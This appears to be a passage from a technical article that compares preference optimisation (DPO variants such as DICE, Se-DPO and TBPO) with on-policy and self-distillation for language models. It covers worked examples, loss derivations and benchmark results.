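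They tested this on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, and the model is scored by its length-corrected win rate. Zephyr-7B started at 12.7%. One round of training on new pairs alone raised its score to only 13.3% without the penalty, compared with 18.9% with it. Doubling the penalty cut the score to 14.4% and made the responses less than half as long.

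After two rounds of the full DICE method, Zephyr-7B reached 20.7%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 18.2% to 27.6%. Two rounds of further DPO on the original pairs raised the Llama model to only 21.0% and lowered Zephyr to 5.0%. The gains from DICE did not continue beyond three rounds.

The implicit reward may not be the best judge for this purpose. It agreed with GPT-4o's preference on 69.8% of 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses, versus 62.4% for an explicit reward model that Chen and colleagues trained on the same data, but later results favour explicit judges. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), repeated DPO reached a win rate of 72.69% with labels from a separate preference model and 66.76% with labels from the implicit reward. Razin and colleagues also found explicit reward models more accurate on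 new responses to general chat prompts.

In the A, B, C example, suppose the developer samples 16 responses from the student and scores each by the log-ratio of the prompted teacher to the student. (DICE instead compares successive versions of one model.) C scores highest, then B, then A. C would be the preferred response in any batch that contained it, but the student writes it only once in a hundred responses, so 85% of batches do not contain it and the usual pair is B over A.

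Suppose also that training can adjust the three logits freely. Each update on this pair raises B's logit, lowers A's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. With $\beta=1$ and the student as the reference model, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.24, 0.75 and 0.01 when the margin reaches 2. The student has learned from the teacher's scores to prefer B to A, but it has not learned the behaviour the developer wanted.

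### Setting the teacher's response against the student's

A developer can have the teacher write a rare response instead of waiting for the student to produce one. The teacher's response is labelled as chosen and the student's response to the same prompt as rejected, without any scoring. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used such pairs in *Open Character Training* to give small models a persona, such as a humorous or a caring assistant. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, had a constitution of about ten first-person statements in its prompt. The students, including Llama 3.1 8B, answered without the constitution. Maiya and colleagues added a per-token KL penalty to the DPO loss, as well as a small SFT term on the chosen responses to counteract any fall in their probability.

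Versions of this method differ in when the student generates its responses and which model serves as the reference. *SODA* (2026) collects the student's responses once, before any training. It then fine-tunes the student on the teacher's text and runs DPO with the fine-tuned student as the reference. Yu and colleagues draw new responses from the current student throughout training and use the prompted teacher as the reference. Earlier, in *Direct Preference Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2024) used a larger teacher as the reference and divided each log-ratio by the response's length to avoid a bias towards short answers.

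In the example, the teacher and the student each write one response. The table shows how often each pair occurs:

| Teacher's response (chosen) | Student writes A | Student writes B | Student writes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.0% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| B | 21.0% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| C | 35.0% | 14.5% | 0.5% |

C is the chosen response in half of the pairs, and the most common pair is C chosen over A. In 23% of pairs the two responses are identical, so their training updates cancel. In another 6% the chosen response has the lower implicit reward, mostly because the teacher happened to write A and the student wrote B.

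Suppose the only training pair is C over A, again with $\beta=1$, the student as the reference model and freely adjustable logits. When the margin reaches 2, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13 and the weight from 0.50 to 0.12, but the student still writes C only about once in twenty responses. B gained the most probability, although it was not in the pair and its logit did not change, because A lost more probability than C gained and the difference went to B.

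These figures depend on the reference model. If the teacher is the reference, the same pair starts at a margin of −5.2, because the student's odds of C against A are far below the teacher's. The starting weight is then 0.99 instead of 0.50, and the target policy also changes.

### What a pair leaves out

In the DICE method, a label records the order of two scores, whereas in the teacher–student method it records only who wrote which response. *TeachBack* states that the label depends on a response's origin and that the method does not check whether the teacher's answer is correct before training on it. When the method trains the model in the teacher's role, it reverses the label so that the student's response is the chosen one, because students without the solution explore and check their work more.

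When responses are labelled by their source, the labels also reflect every difference between the two sources. Maiya and colleagues' teacher had a constitution, but it was also a different model from their students. Their pairs therefore favour whatever distinguishes GLM 4.5 Air from Llama, including habits unrelated to the persona. Using the same model with a longer prompt as the teacher removes this difference, but the prompt's incidental effects remain.

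Preference labels also leave out the size of the difference. In the example, the implicit rewards of C and A are 5.2 apart, while those of B and A are 1.3 apart. Both pairs get the same label, and if the student is the reference model, both start with a weight of 0.5. Many noisy judgments of the same pair could reveal the strength of a preference, because the labels would vary more when the difference is small, but a rule that always picks the highest score gives the same label every time.

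A pair also provides no information about other responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the loss contains no explicit signal to make a good response more likely if that response is absent from the data, however low the loss becomes. Such a response may still become more likely, since a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses and training on one affects others. But this depends on how the model generalises, and the B over A pair shows that the loss can fall without C becoming more likely.

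Finally, the label applies to the whole response and does not identify which tokens made it better or worse. A long solution with one false step gets the same label as one with twenty if each is the rejected response in its pair.

### Spreading the signal over tokens

Many recent methods try to correct this last omission. *TD-DPO* (2026) sorts them into methods that weight tokens, methods that train on a few selected tokens and methods that draw on richer signals. According to *GAW-PO* (2026), one method takes its token weights from the gap between two contrasting language models and another from gradients, while the token-level DPO of Zeng, Liu and colleagues still weights all tokens equally. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) takes its weights from attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens.

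*Se-DPO* derives the weights from the model being trained. It multiplies each token's implicit reward by a credit $c_t$ before summing the rewards into the margin, whereas ordinary DPO has $c_t=1$ throughout. A small network computes the credit from the size of the token's implicit reward and the entropy of the reference model's prediction at that position. The rationale is that the implicit reward is noisier where this entropy is high, so a large value there is less informative. The credits in each response must average 1, so the network can move weight between tokens but cannot scale all of it up or down. Roughly the first 4% of training uses ordinary DPO, while the implicit rewards are still close to zero.

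The pairs in these experiments were the best and worst of five responses from the model itself, as ranked by a separate reward model. With Llama 3 8B and one of two such reward models, the results were:

| Measure | DPO | Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 40.8% | 50.6% |
| The same, corrected for length | 38.2% | 47.4% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 36.2% | 43.3% |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 8.2 | 6.9 |

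When the credits were computed once and then frozen, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was only 41.2%, so most of the gain came from updating them. Training a smaller model took 6.85% longer than with DPO. The drop on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, is a serious drawback. In a run with the other reward model, Se-DPO scored above 9 on writing and role-play but only 4.5 on reasoning, 4.6 on coding and 3.9 on mathematics. One possible reason is that the credit network is trained to lower the preference loss, which rewards favouring tokens that widen the margin, even if those tokens did not make the response better.

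Nguyen and colleagues change the comparison with token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry model at every position, so each position has its own margin and weight. In DPO, the normalising term $\log Z$ cancels because both responses follow the same prompt. But the tenth tokens of two responses follow different openings, which may already differ in quality, so their normalising terms do not cancel. Without a correction, a token would get credit for everything before it. TBPO corrects for the difference with either a small network that estimates the missing term or an estimate based on the KL divergence between the reference model and the policy.

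Both versions had higher average scores than DPO across six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The better version averaged 60.95 against DPO's 59.30 with Mistral 7B, and 70.50 against 66.24 with Llama 3 8B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two models gained about 4.5 and 5 points. The two corrections performed almost equally well, which suggests that the comparison at each position matters more than the method of estimating the missing term. In a test on 200 dialogue prompts, two language-model judges compared each method's responses with the dataset's preferred responses. TBPO had the highest length-corrected win rates and the shortest responses.

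However, TBPO uses no more information than DPO about which tokens mattered. It assumes that a preference for a whole response carries over to each of its tokens, which is doubtful when the chosen response has a weak opening or makes the same points in a different order. It also compares tokens only up to the length of the shorter response, so the end of the longer one has no direct effect on the loss.

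Neither Se-DPO nor TBPO adds information about responses outside the pair. In the A, B, C example, each response is one token long, so Se-DPO's credit is always 1 and its loss equals DPO's. TBPO's loss has a different shape but still compares only C with A. Neither loss uses the teacher's probability for B.

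## Matching the teacher token by token

In token-level distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for the possible tokens at each position, including those that a preference pair leaves out. The developer decides where the training text comes from, which divergence to minimise and how many of the teacher's probabilities to use.

### Who writes the text

The general loss is

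$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_{l=1}^{L}D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<l}),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<l})\big)\Big],$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that writes the responses and $D$ is a divergence between two next-token distributions.

In off-policy distillation, the teacher typically generates the text, and the usual loss at each position is the forward KL. If the teacher's probabilities are unavailable, the developer uses SFT instead, which gives a noisier signal.

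On-policy distillation repeats these steps:

1. The current student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the prompt and the student's response in a single pass, which gives its next-token probabilities at every position. It writes nothing itself.
3. The developer computes the divergence at each position and updates the student, treating the text and the teacher's probabilities as fixed.

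If the student makes a mistake early in a solution, the teacher's probabilities after that point show how the teacher would continue from the mistake.

The idea of asking an expert about situations the learner gets into comes from DAgger, an older imitation learning algorithm. Two methods from 2023, generalised knowledge distillation (GKD) and MiniLLM, brought it to language models. GKD lets the developer set the share of student-written responses and choose the divergence separately. MiniLLM minimises the reverse KL over whole responses. As Song and Zheng explain, it scores each token by the log-ratios from that position to the end of the response, so an early token's score also reflects the tokens after it, unlike in the update above. MiniLLM also needed safeguards, including mixing the teacher into the sampling and correcting for length. Without them, the student could learn to write short,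 repetitive or meaningless responses even as the reverse KL fell.

### What each divergence penalises

The student in the A, B, C example starts with a reverse KL of 0.83 nats, mostly from writing A too often, and a forward KL of 1.72 nats, mostly from writing C too rarely. (A nat is the unit of information when the logarithms are natural.)

Suppose training corrects the ratio of A to B but leaves the probability of C unchanged, giving the student probabilities of about 0.40, 0.59 and 0.01 for A, B and C. The reverse KL falls by almost a quarter, to 0.64. The forward KL falls only to 1.61, because the student still almost never writes C.

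### The full vocabulary, the top tokens or one sampled token

At a given position, write $p(v)$ for the student's probability of token $v$ and $q(v)$ for the teacher's. The full-vocabulary loss for reverse KL is the divergence itself:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{full}}=\sum_{v}p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The top-$k$ loss keeps only a small set $S$ of tokens, usually the $k$ that the student considers most likely. It rescales both models' probabilities so that they add up to 1 within the set:

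$$\mathcal L_{\text{top-}k}=\sum_{v\in S}p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{q_S(v)},\qquad p_S(v)=\frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u\in S}p(u)},$$

with $q_S$ defined in the same way.

The cheapest version uses only the token that the student wrote. It works because the gradient of the reverse KL is an average over the student's own tokens:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb E_{v\sim p}\Big[\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\,\nabla_\theta\log p(v)\Big].$$

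One sampled token therefore gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is correct on average. The corresponding loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sample}}=\mathrm{sg}\Big[\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\Big]\log p(v),\qquad v\sim p,$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) means that training treats the bracket as a constant. This detail is essential. Differentiating the log-ratio directly would leave only $\nabla_\theta\log p(v)$, which averages to zero over the student's tokens, so the student would learn nothing from the teacher. With the sign reversed, the log-ratio is the token's implicit reward, with the teacher as the policy and the current student as the reference model.

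The three losses have very different sizes in Qwen3, a family of open models with a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens:

| Loss | Terms per position in Qwen3 | Estimate of the reverse KL in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 151,646 | 0.83 |
| Top $k$ | $k$, for example 16 | 0.19 with $k=2$ |
| Sampled token | 1 | 1.25, −0.03 or −3.91 (average 0.83) |

For a response of 8,192 tokens, the full vocabulary means about 1.2 billion probabilities per model, or 2.5 gigabytes at two bytes each. With $k=16$ there are about 131,000. (Training time does not grow in the same proportion, since a model has to compute a score for every token before softmax can give the probability of any one of them.)

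The sampled-token estimate takes little compute but is noisy. In the example, it is 1.25 when the student writes A, −0.03 when it writes B and −3.91 when it writes C, with an average of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.75. Song and Zheng describe vOPD, a method that reduces this noise by subtracting the average score at each position, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. In the example, this changes A's score from −1.25 to −0.42 and B's from 0.03 to 0.86.

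The top-$k$ loss has a different problem. With $k=2$ it compares only A and B, so it reaches zero once their ratio is right, even if the student has learned nothing about C. In the example, this happens when the student gives A, B and C probabilities of roughly 0.40, 0.59 and 0.01. *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (Meng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by computing the contributions of the top tokens exactly and adding a sampled-token term whenever the student writes a token outside the top $k$. The result is correct on average, but the student in the example samples C, and so gets the correction for it, only about once in a hundred draws.

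The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, and the students were two smaller ones. The scores below are average accuracies on seven mathematics benchmarks. The teacher scored 47.7%.

| Loss | 4B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 21.8% | 17.7% |
| Sampled token | 40.7% | 24.2% |
| Top 16 | 40.7% | 24.8% |
| Top 16 with correction | 45.1% | 28.9% |

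Using the sampled token worked almost as well as using the top 16 tokens, and only the sampled token gives an unbiased signal. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) also found that the sampled token did about as well as the top 4, 16 or 64 tokens, and that only the top 1 was clearly worse. A less noisy signal therefore seems to help little if it is biased.

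Meng and colleagues did not test the full vocabulary because of the computing resources it requires, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses it. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the sampled-token estimate has high variance and often makes training unstable. The company distilled more than ten specialist models into one student by minimising a weighted sum of reverse KLs. To save memory, it stored each teacher's last internal state at every position instead of a score for each of more than 100,000 tokens, and recomputed the scores during training. It also sorted the training examples by teacher, so only one teacher's output layer had to be in a processor's memory at a time.

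### The case for dense signals

The best-known argument for on-policy distillation is *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025. It implements the sampled-token loss in ordinary reinforcement learning software. The student generates several responses to each prompt, the teacher computes each token's log-probability, and the reward for a token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If the software already penalises divergence from a reference model, replacing that model with the teacher takes only a one-line change.

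In one example, the student had to work out how many ice cubes were left in a hot frying pan. It treated the puzzle as pure arithmetic and gave a wrong number. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the misguided steps, but barely penalised the wrong final answer because it followed predictably from the text before it.

In the main experiment, SFT on 400,000 responses from a reasoning model brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on the 2024 AIME problems. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts with four responses each. Extrapolating from the SFT results, Thinking Machines Lab estimated that further SFT would need about two million prompts to reach the same score. On that estimate, distillation needed about 9 times less computation if the SFT data already existed, and 30 times less if the teacher still had to generate it. These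 figures assume the computation of a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although the run used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better than the larger teacher.

A result from Qwen3's developers inspired this experiment. They started from a similar model that scored 55.0% and raised the score to 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, or to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation.

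Thinking Machines Lab also made a more direct comparison. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, then distilled the resulting model back into the original. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach its final level, and distillation recovered that level in fewer than 10. Distillation also worked with shorter responses and smaller batches, so it used 50 to 100 times less computation in total, excluding the computation needed to produce the teacher. The comparison shows that copying a strategy takes much less computation than finding it, so distillation can replace reinforcement learning only where a suitable teacher already exists.

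The company attributes the difference to how much information each episode (one response and its feedback) provides. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, however long the response, and averages only about 0.08 bits if the student succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore supplies $O(1)$ bits per episode, while distillation supplies $O(N)$ bits for a response of $N$ tokens, so the student can learn a great deal from a single prompt. In another test, the student trained on 5,120 of its own responses to one mathematics problem and roughly matched the teacher's AIME score.

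Distillation can also restore behaviour that other training has damaged. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, which taught it facts but made it worse at following instructions. It then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general chat prompts:

| Model | Questions about the company | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
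| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

The bit count is an upper limit on what a student can learn from an episode, and the useful part may be much smaller. Li and colleagues found that the teacher's advantage shrinks as the student's text gets longer. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens of a student's solution, it was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points more accurate. In their distillation runs, responses of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens worked best. At 15,000 tokens, training became unstable, and the instability started at the end of the responses and spread towards the beginning.

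### A teacher that has seen the answer

A developer without a stronger model can use the student itself as a prompted teacher. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD) for mathematics problems with known solutions.

The student's prompt contains only the problem, such as finding the derivative of $3x^2+2x-5$ at $x=2$. The teacher's prompt adds a reference solution, whose answer is 14, and an instruction to understand it and then solve the problem in its own way. The student writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens. Both models then process this attempt, each after its own prompt, and training compares their next-token distributions over the full vocabulary at every position. For example, if the student has written "6x" for the first term of the derivative, a teacher that has seen the solution should give a high probability to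 "+ 2" next.

The teacher keeps its initial weights throughout training, and only the student's weights change. Zhao and colleagues found that freezing the teacher made training more stable and kept the student from drifting too far from the original model. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so the teacher and student can share a single copy of the original weights.

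The loss is the forward KL with a cap $\tau$ on the contribution of each vocabulary entry:

$$\sum_v\min\Big(q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)},\;\tau\Big).$$

The cap limits the influence of style, and training could collapse without it. Before training, the average divergence for Qwen3-1.7B was 0.85 on words such as "wait" and "therefore" but only 0.14 on mathematical terms. Part of this gap arose because the teacher was in Qwen3's step-by-step "thinking" mode and the student was not.

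A low cap could also block the behaviour a developer wants to install. A term above the cap is a constant, so it has no gradient. In the A, B, C example, C's term is 1.96, so with a cap of 1, training would fit only A and B, and the student's probabilities would end up near 0.40, 0.60 and 0.

Zhao and colleagues compared OPSD with SFT on the reference solutions and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a problem and rewards the correct ones relative to the group's average. The figures are average accuracies on three sets of competition problems:

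| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 61.2% | 61.8% |
| SFT | 35.8% | 58.6% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, best scores | 37.7% | 62.7% | 64.0% |
| OPSD, after 100 steps | 42.5% | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| OPSD, best scores | 43.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |

The smallest model clearly improved. For the other two, OPSD beat GRPO by less than one point, and only if one picks the best checkpoint for each set of problems. More impressively, OPSD used one response of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. GRPO also provides no training signal for a problem when all eight answers are right or all are wrong, and within 100 steps this was the case for more than half of its batches. SFT lowered the scores, probably because the reference solutions were short and trained the models to reason less.

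On the 2025 AIME problems, forward KL raised the 1.7B model's score from 36.7% to 41.1% after 100 steps, while reverse KL lowered it to 35.0%. Letting the student write 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024 brought no consistent gain. The 4B model solved 84.1% of the AIME problems at least once in eight attempts when trained with the full-vocabulary loss, compared with 82.1% with the sampled-token loss.

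OPSD does not check whether the student's attempt is correct, and Zhao and colleagues note that the short attempts usually stop before they reach an answer. The method also depends on the teacher understanding the solution. If a problem is too hard for the model, showing it the solution does not make it a useful teacher.

The largest disagreements between teacher and student may also have little to do with the student's mistakes. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* studied self-distillation on programming tasks and identified the token in each response where the two disagreed most. In 45% to 71% of cases, that token had nothing to do with the program's logic; it might be part of a comment, for example. The token was the main cause of the failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases, although it could still influence what the model wrote next.

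Among the other self-distillation methods that Song and Zheng describe, SDFT gives the teacher an expert's demonstration, and SDPO gives it feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message from a program. In both, the teacher can change slowly with the student instead of staying frozen. OPCD gives the teacher system instructions or lessons from earlier attempts, which makes it the closest of these methods to distilling a constitution.

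### Access and tokenizers

All of these methods require the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. The sampled-token loss needs one number per position, while the top-$k$ and full-vocabulary losses need more of the distribution. A service that returns only finished text provides none of these probabilities. Developers can still train on the teacher's answers or have the teacher judge the student's answers, but neither gives them a target for each token.

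The teacher and student must also divide text into tokens the same way. If "learning" is one token for the teacher and two for the student, the student's probability for "learn" has no direct counterpart in the teacher's vocabulary. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists software that supports distillation between different tokenizers, but the conversion can cause problems. Song and Zheng describe a method that converts the teacher's probabilities into probabilities for byte sequences. In one programming experiment, the method's targets for spaces ruined the indentation of the student's code until the developers excluded those positions. In a separate study of three model pairs, students did better when training used only the tokens in both vocabularies than when it also compared scores for longer stretches of text.

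Self-distillation avoids both difficulties, since the developer already has the model's probabilities and both roles use the same tokenizer.

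## Whether the two methods aim at the same model

With unlimited data and a student that can represent any distribution over responses, token-level distillation leads to the teacher. DPO can lead to the same model, but only with certain combinations of preference pairs, reference model and $\beta$. Other combinations carry the student past the teacher, leave it short, or give training no stopping point. (Derivations and example figures without a named source are original here.)

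### Where distillation ends

Forward KL, reverse KL and the SFT loss on the teacher's responses all have their minimum where the student's distribution equals the teacher's.

The source of the training text doesn't change which model token-level distillation aims at. Softmax gives every token some probability, so with unlimited sampling, any model's text eventually includes every possible opening of a response. A student that matches the teacher's next-token probabilities after every opening also matches its distribution over whole responses. The top-$k$ loss without a correction is an exception, because it ignores tokens outside the top $k$.

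### Where DPO ends

Suppose the chosen responses come from a distribution $P_+$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $P_-$. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the data contain $a$ chosen over $b$ with frequency $P_+(a)P_-(b)$, and the reverse with frequency $P_+(b)P_-(a)$. The DPO loss is that of a yes-or-no classifier, so it is lowest when the predicted probability that $a$ beats $b$ equals its actual share of wins. The scores must then satisfy

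$$s(a)-s(b)=\log\frac{P_+(a)\,P_-(b)}{P_+(b)\,P_-(a)}.$$

A single score does this for every pair at once:

$$s(y)=\log\frac{P_+(y)}{P_-(y)}+\text{constant}.$$

Choi, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents*, prove that no other score does as well. In DPO the score is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{P_+(y)}{P_-(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

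Now let the teacher $\pi_T$ write the chosen responses and the original student $\pi_S$ the rejected ones, with $\pi_S$ also as the reference model. In the A, B, C example, C is chosen over A in 35.0% of pairs and A over C in 0.2%. C therefore wins 175 times for each loss, and the best margin is $\log 175$, or 5.2, which is exactly the gap between the two implicit rewards. The optimum is $\pi_S(\pi_T/\pi_S)^{1/\beta}$, rescaled to add up to 1:

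| $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.986 |
| 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

The optimal student matches the teacher only when $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, it writes C almost every time. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), which introduced SPIN, proves the same formula with human demonstrations in place of the teacher's responses.

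DPO overshoots the teacher when $\beta$ is below 1. According to *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), $\beta$ is the KL coefficient divided by the amount of noise in the labels. Teacher–student pairs have the win rates of a judge with noise of 1 and a reward of $\log(\pi_T/\pi_S)$, so $\beta$ equals the KL coefficient for these pairs. The teacher is the best policy for that reward when the KL coefficient is 1, and a smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty for leaving the reference model.

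### Other pairs and other reference models

The optimum also depends on who writes the rejected responses and which model is the reference. In the table, "current student" means that the developer draws new rejected responses throughout training:

| Rejected responses from | Reference model | Optimum, before rescaling | C at $\beta=1$ | C at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original student | Original student | $\pi_S(\pi_T/\pi_S)^{1/\beta}$ | 0.50 | almost 1 |
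| Original student | Teacher | $\pi_T(\pi_T/\pi_S)^{1/\beta}$ | 0.986 | almost 1 |
| Current student | Original student | $(\pi_T\,\pi_S^{\beta})^{1/(1+\beta)}$ | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Current student | Teacher | $\pi_T$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second row approximates *SODA*, which fine-tunes the student on the teacher's text before using it as the reference. If that step worked perfectly, DPO would then push the student beyond a teacher it already matched. In the third row, the chosen and rejected responses become more alike as the student approaches the teacher, so the pull of the reference model stops it short. With the teacher as the reference, as in the last row, there is no such pull. (Yu and colleagues, who also use the teacher as the reference, aim at a version of it reweighted by a reward.)

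SPIN instead works in rounds. After each round, the newly trained model becomes both the reference and the source of rejected responses. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning* proves that training leaves a model unchanged if it already matches the demonstrations, whatever the value of $\beta$. This does not guarantee that the rounds will produce such a model. If each round reaches its optimum, the log-ratio between student and teacher is multiplied by $1-1/\beta$, apart from an additive constant. The student then converges on the teacher only if $\beta$ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, its probability of C alternates between 0.986 and 0.01, and below 0.5 each round overshoots by more than the last. In practice, rounds stop well before the optimum, which may prevent these oscillations.

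The general formula also applies when the pairs come from two models unrelated to the student. For example, the chosen responses could come from a small model after reinforcement learning and the rejected ones from the same model before that training, with a stronger student as the reference. The optimum is then the same as in Direct-OPD (Feng and colleagues), with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, approach the problem from the other side. They assume that the chosen responses come from the reference model, which is roughly true when developers have fine-tuned it on those responses, and ask who should write the rejected ones. Their name for the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, rescaled to add up to 1, is the differential information distribution. It describes what has to change to turn the reference model into the target $\pi^*$.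 They prove that if the preferences reflect this ratio, DPO's log-ratio is the only form of reward with which preference training recovers the target. The ideal source of rejected responses is

$$P_-(y)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}.$$

In the example with $\beta=1$, the student would write the chosen responses, and the rejected ones would be A 89.7% of the time, B 10.3% and C less than 0.01%. DPO would then give the student the teacher's probabilities, even though the teacher wrote none of the responses. Won and colleagues checked the result on small artificial distributions with targets that were sharper or flatter than the reference. DPO converged to the target and came closer to it than four other preference losses. The formula also bears on a practical dispute about whether rejected responses should be much worse than the chosen ones or only slightly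 worse. Recovering a given target depends on how often each response appears among the chosen and the rejected responses.

### Fixed labels and random labels

A developer can also take both responses from the student and label them with the teacher's implicit reward, $\log(\pi_T/\pi_S)$. If the developer always labels the higher-scoring response as preferred, C beats B and B beats A every time. Each pair's loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows, so there is no finite optimum. The student moves towards writing C with probability 1, whatever $\beta$ is. A teacher with probabilities of 0.69, 0.29 and 0.02 would produce the same labels and so the same limit, even though it hardly differs from the student.

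The remedy is to draw each label at random, with the probability the Bradley–Terry model assigns to it. C then beats A in 99.4% of their comparisons, C beats B in 98.0%, and B beats A in 78.4%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that DPO has the same optimum as penalised reinforcement learning when labels follow this model, and that every policy is the optimum for its own implicit reward. With these random labels, DPO therefore has the teacher as its optimum at $\beta=1$.

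Pairing the teacher's responses with the student's gives the same win rates without any scoring. B is chosen over A in 21.0% of those pairs and A over B in 5.8%, so B wins 78.4% of the pairs that contain both. In roughly 6% of pairs, the chosen response has the lower implicit reward. These pairs keep the optimum at the teacher's probabilities, so a developer who removed them because they look like labelling errors would also remove the finite optimum.

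If the scores are known, sampling preference labels from them wastes information. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses methods that instead train the policy's implicit reward margin to match the difference between two scores. In theory, their error with $n$ examples shrinks as $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for sampled preferences. For C and A, such a method would aim for a margin of 5.2 and not push it higher.

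### The first step and the rest of the path

DPO on teacher–student pairs starts out in the same direction as fine-tuning on the teacher's responses. With the student as the reference model, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. If the student also writes the rejected responses, the expected gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_T}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]\Big).$$

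The second average is zero, because a model's probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=0.$$

The remaining term is $\beta/2$ times the gradient of the SFT loss on teacher samples. The rejected responses on average contribute nothing to this first step.

In the example, the step changes the logits of A, B and C in proportion to the teacher's probabilities minus the student's, which are −0.50, +0.01 and +0.49. Reverse-KL distillation also has the teacher as its target, but its first step changes the logits in the proportions −0.30, +0.25 and +0.05. It raises B's logit five times as much as C's because the student rarely generates C.

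DPO and SFT diverge after the first step. The SFT gradient disappears once the student matches the teacher, but the DPO gradient disappears only when the opposing pairs balance. When the student has reached the teacher's probabilities with $\beta=1$, the pair C over A has a margin of 5.2 and a weight of 0.006, while the reverse pair has a weight of 0.994. Since the first pair is 175 times as common, the two pushes cancel. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin at the same point is only 0.52 and the weights are 0.37 and 0.63. The push towards C is then about 100 times as strong as the push against it, so the student's preference for C over A grows stronger than the teacher's.

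### Origin is not usefulness

The ratio $P_+/P_-$ measures how strongly a response points to one source rather than the other. Choi and colleagues stress that the best score reflects which input the teacher had, not how useful its action was. They study agents that work inside a harness, the software that manages a model's context, tools and feedback. At each step, they query the same teacher with and without the harness's information, and train the student to prefer the action chosen with it. They drop a pair if the preferred action contradicts the harness's records, for example by using an object the agent does not hold. This check removes some useless actions but does not remove actions that are valid but wrong.

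The contrast between chosen and rejected responses provides information that imitation cannot. Suppose a teacher with the harness chooses between two actions with equal probability, but without it might choose the first either 75% or 25% of the time. Distillation from the teacher with the harness is identical in both cases, while the preference term favours whichever action the teacher chooses less often without the harness. This difference matters only if the rejected responses carry information that the student's own distribution does not. In the simple teacher–student case with $\beta=1$, both methods lead to the same model.

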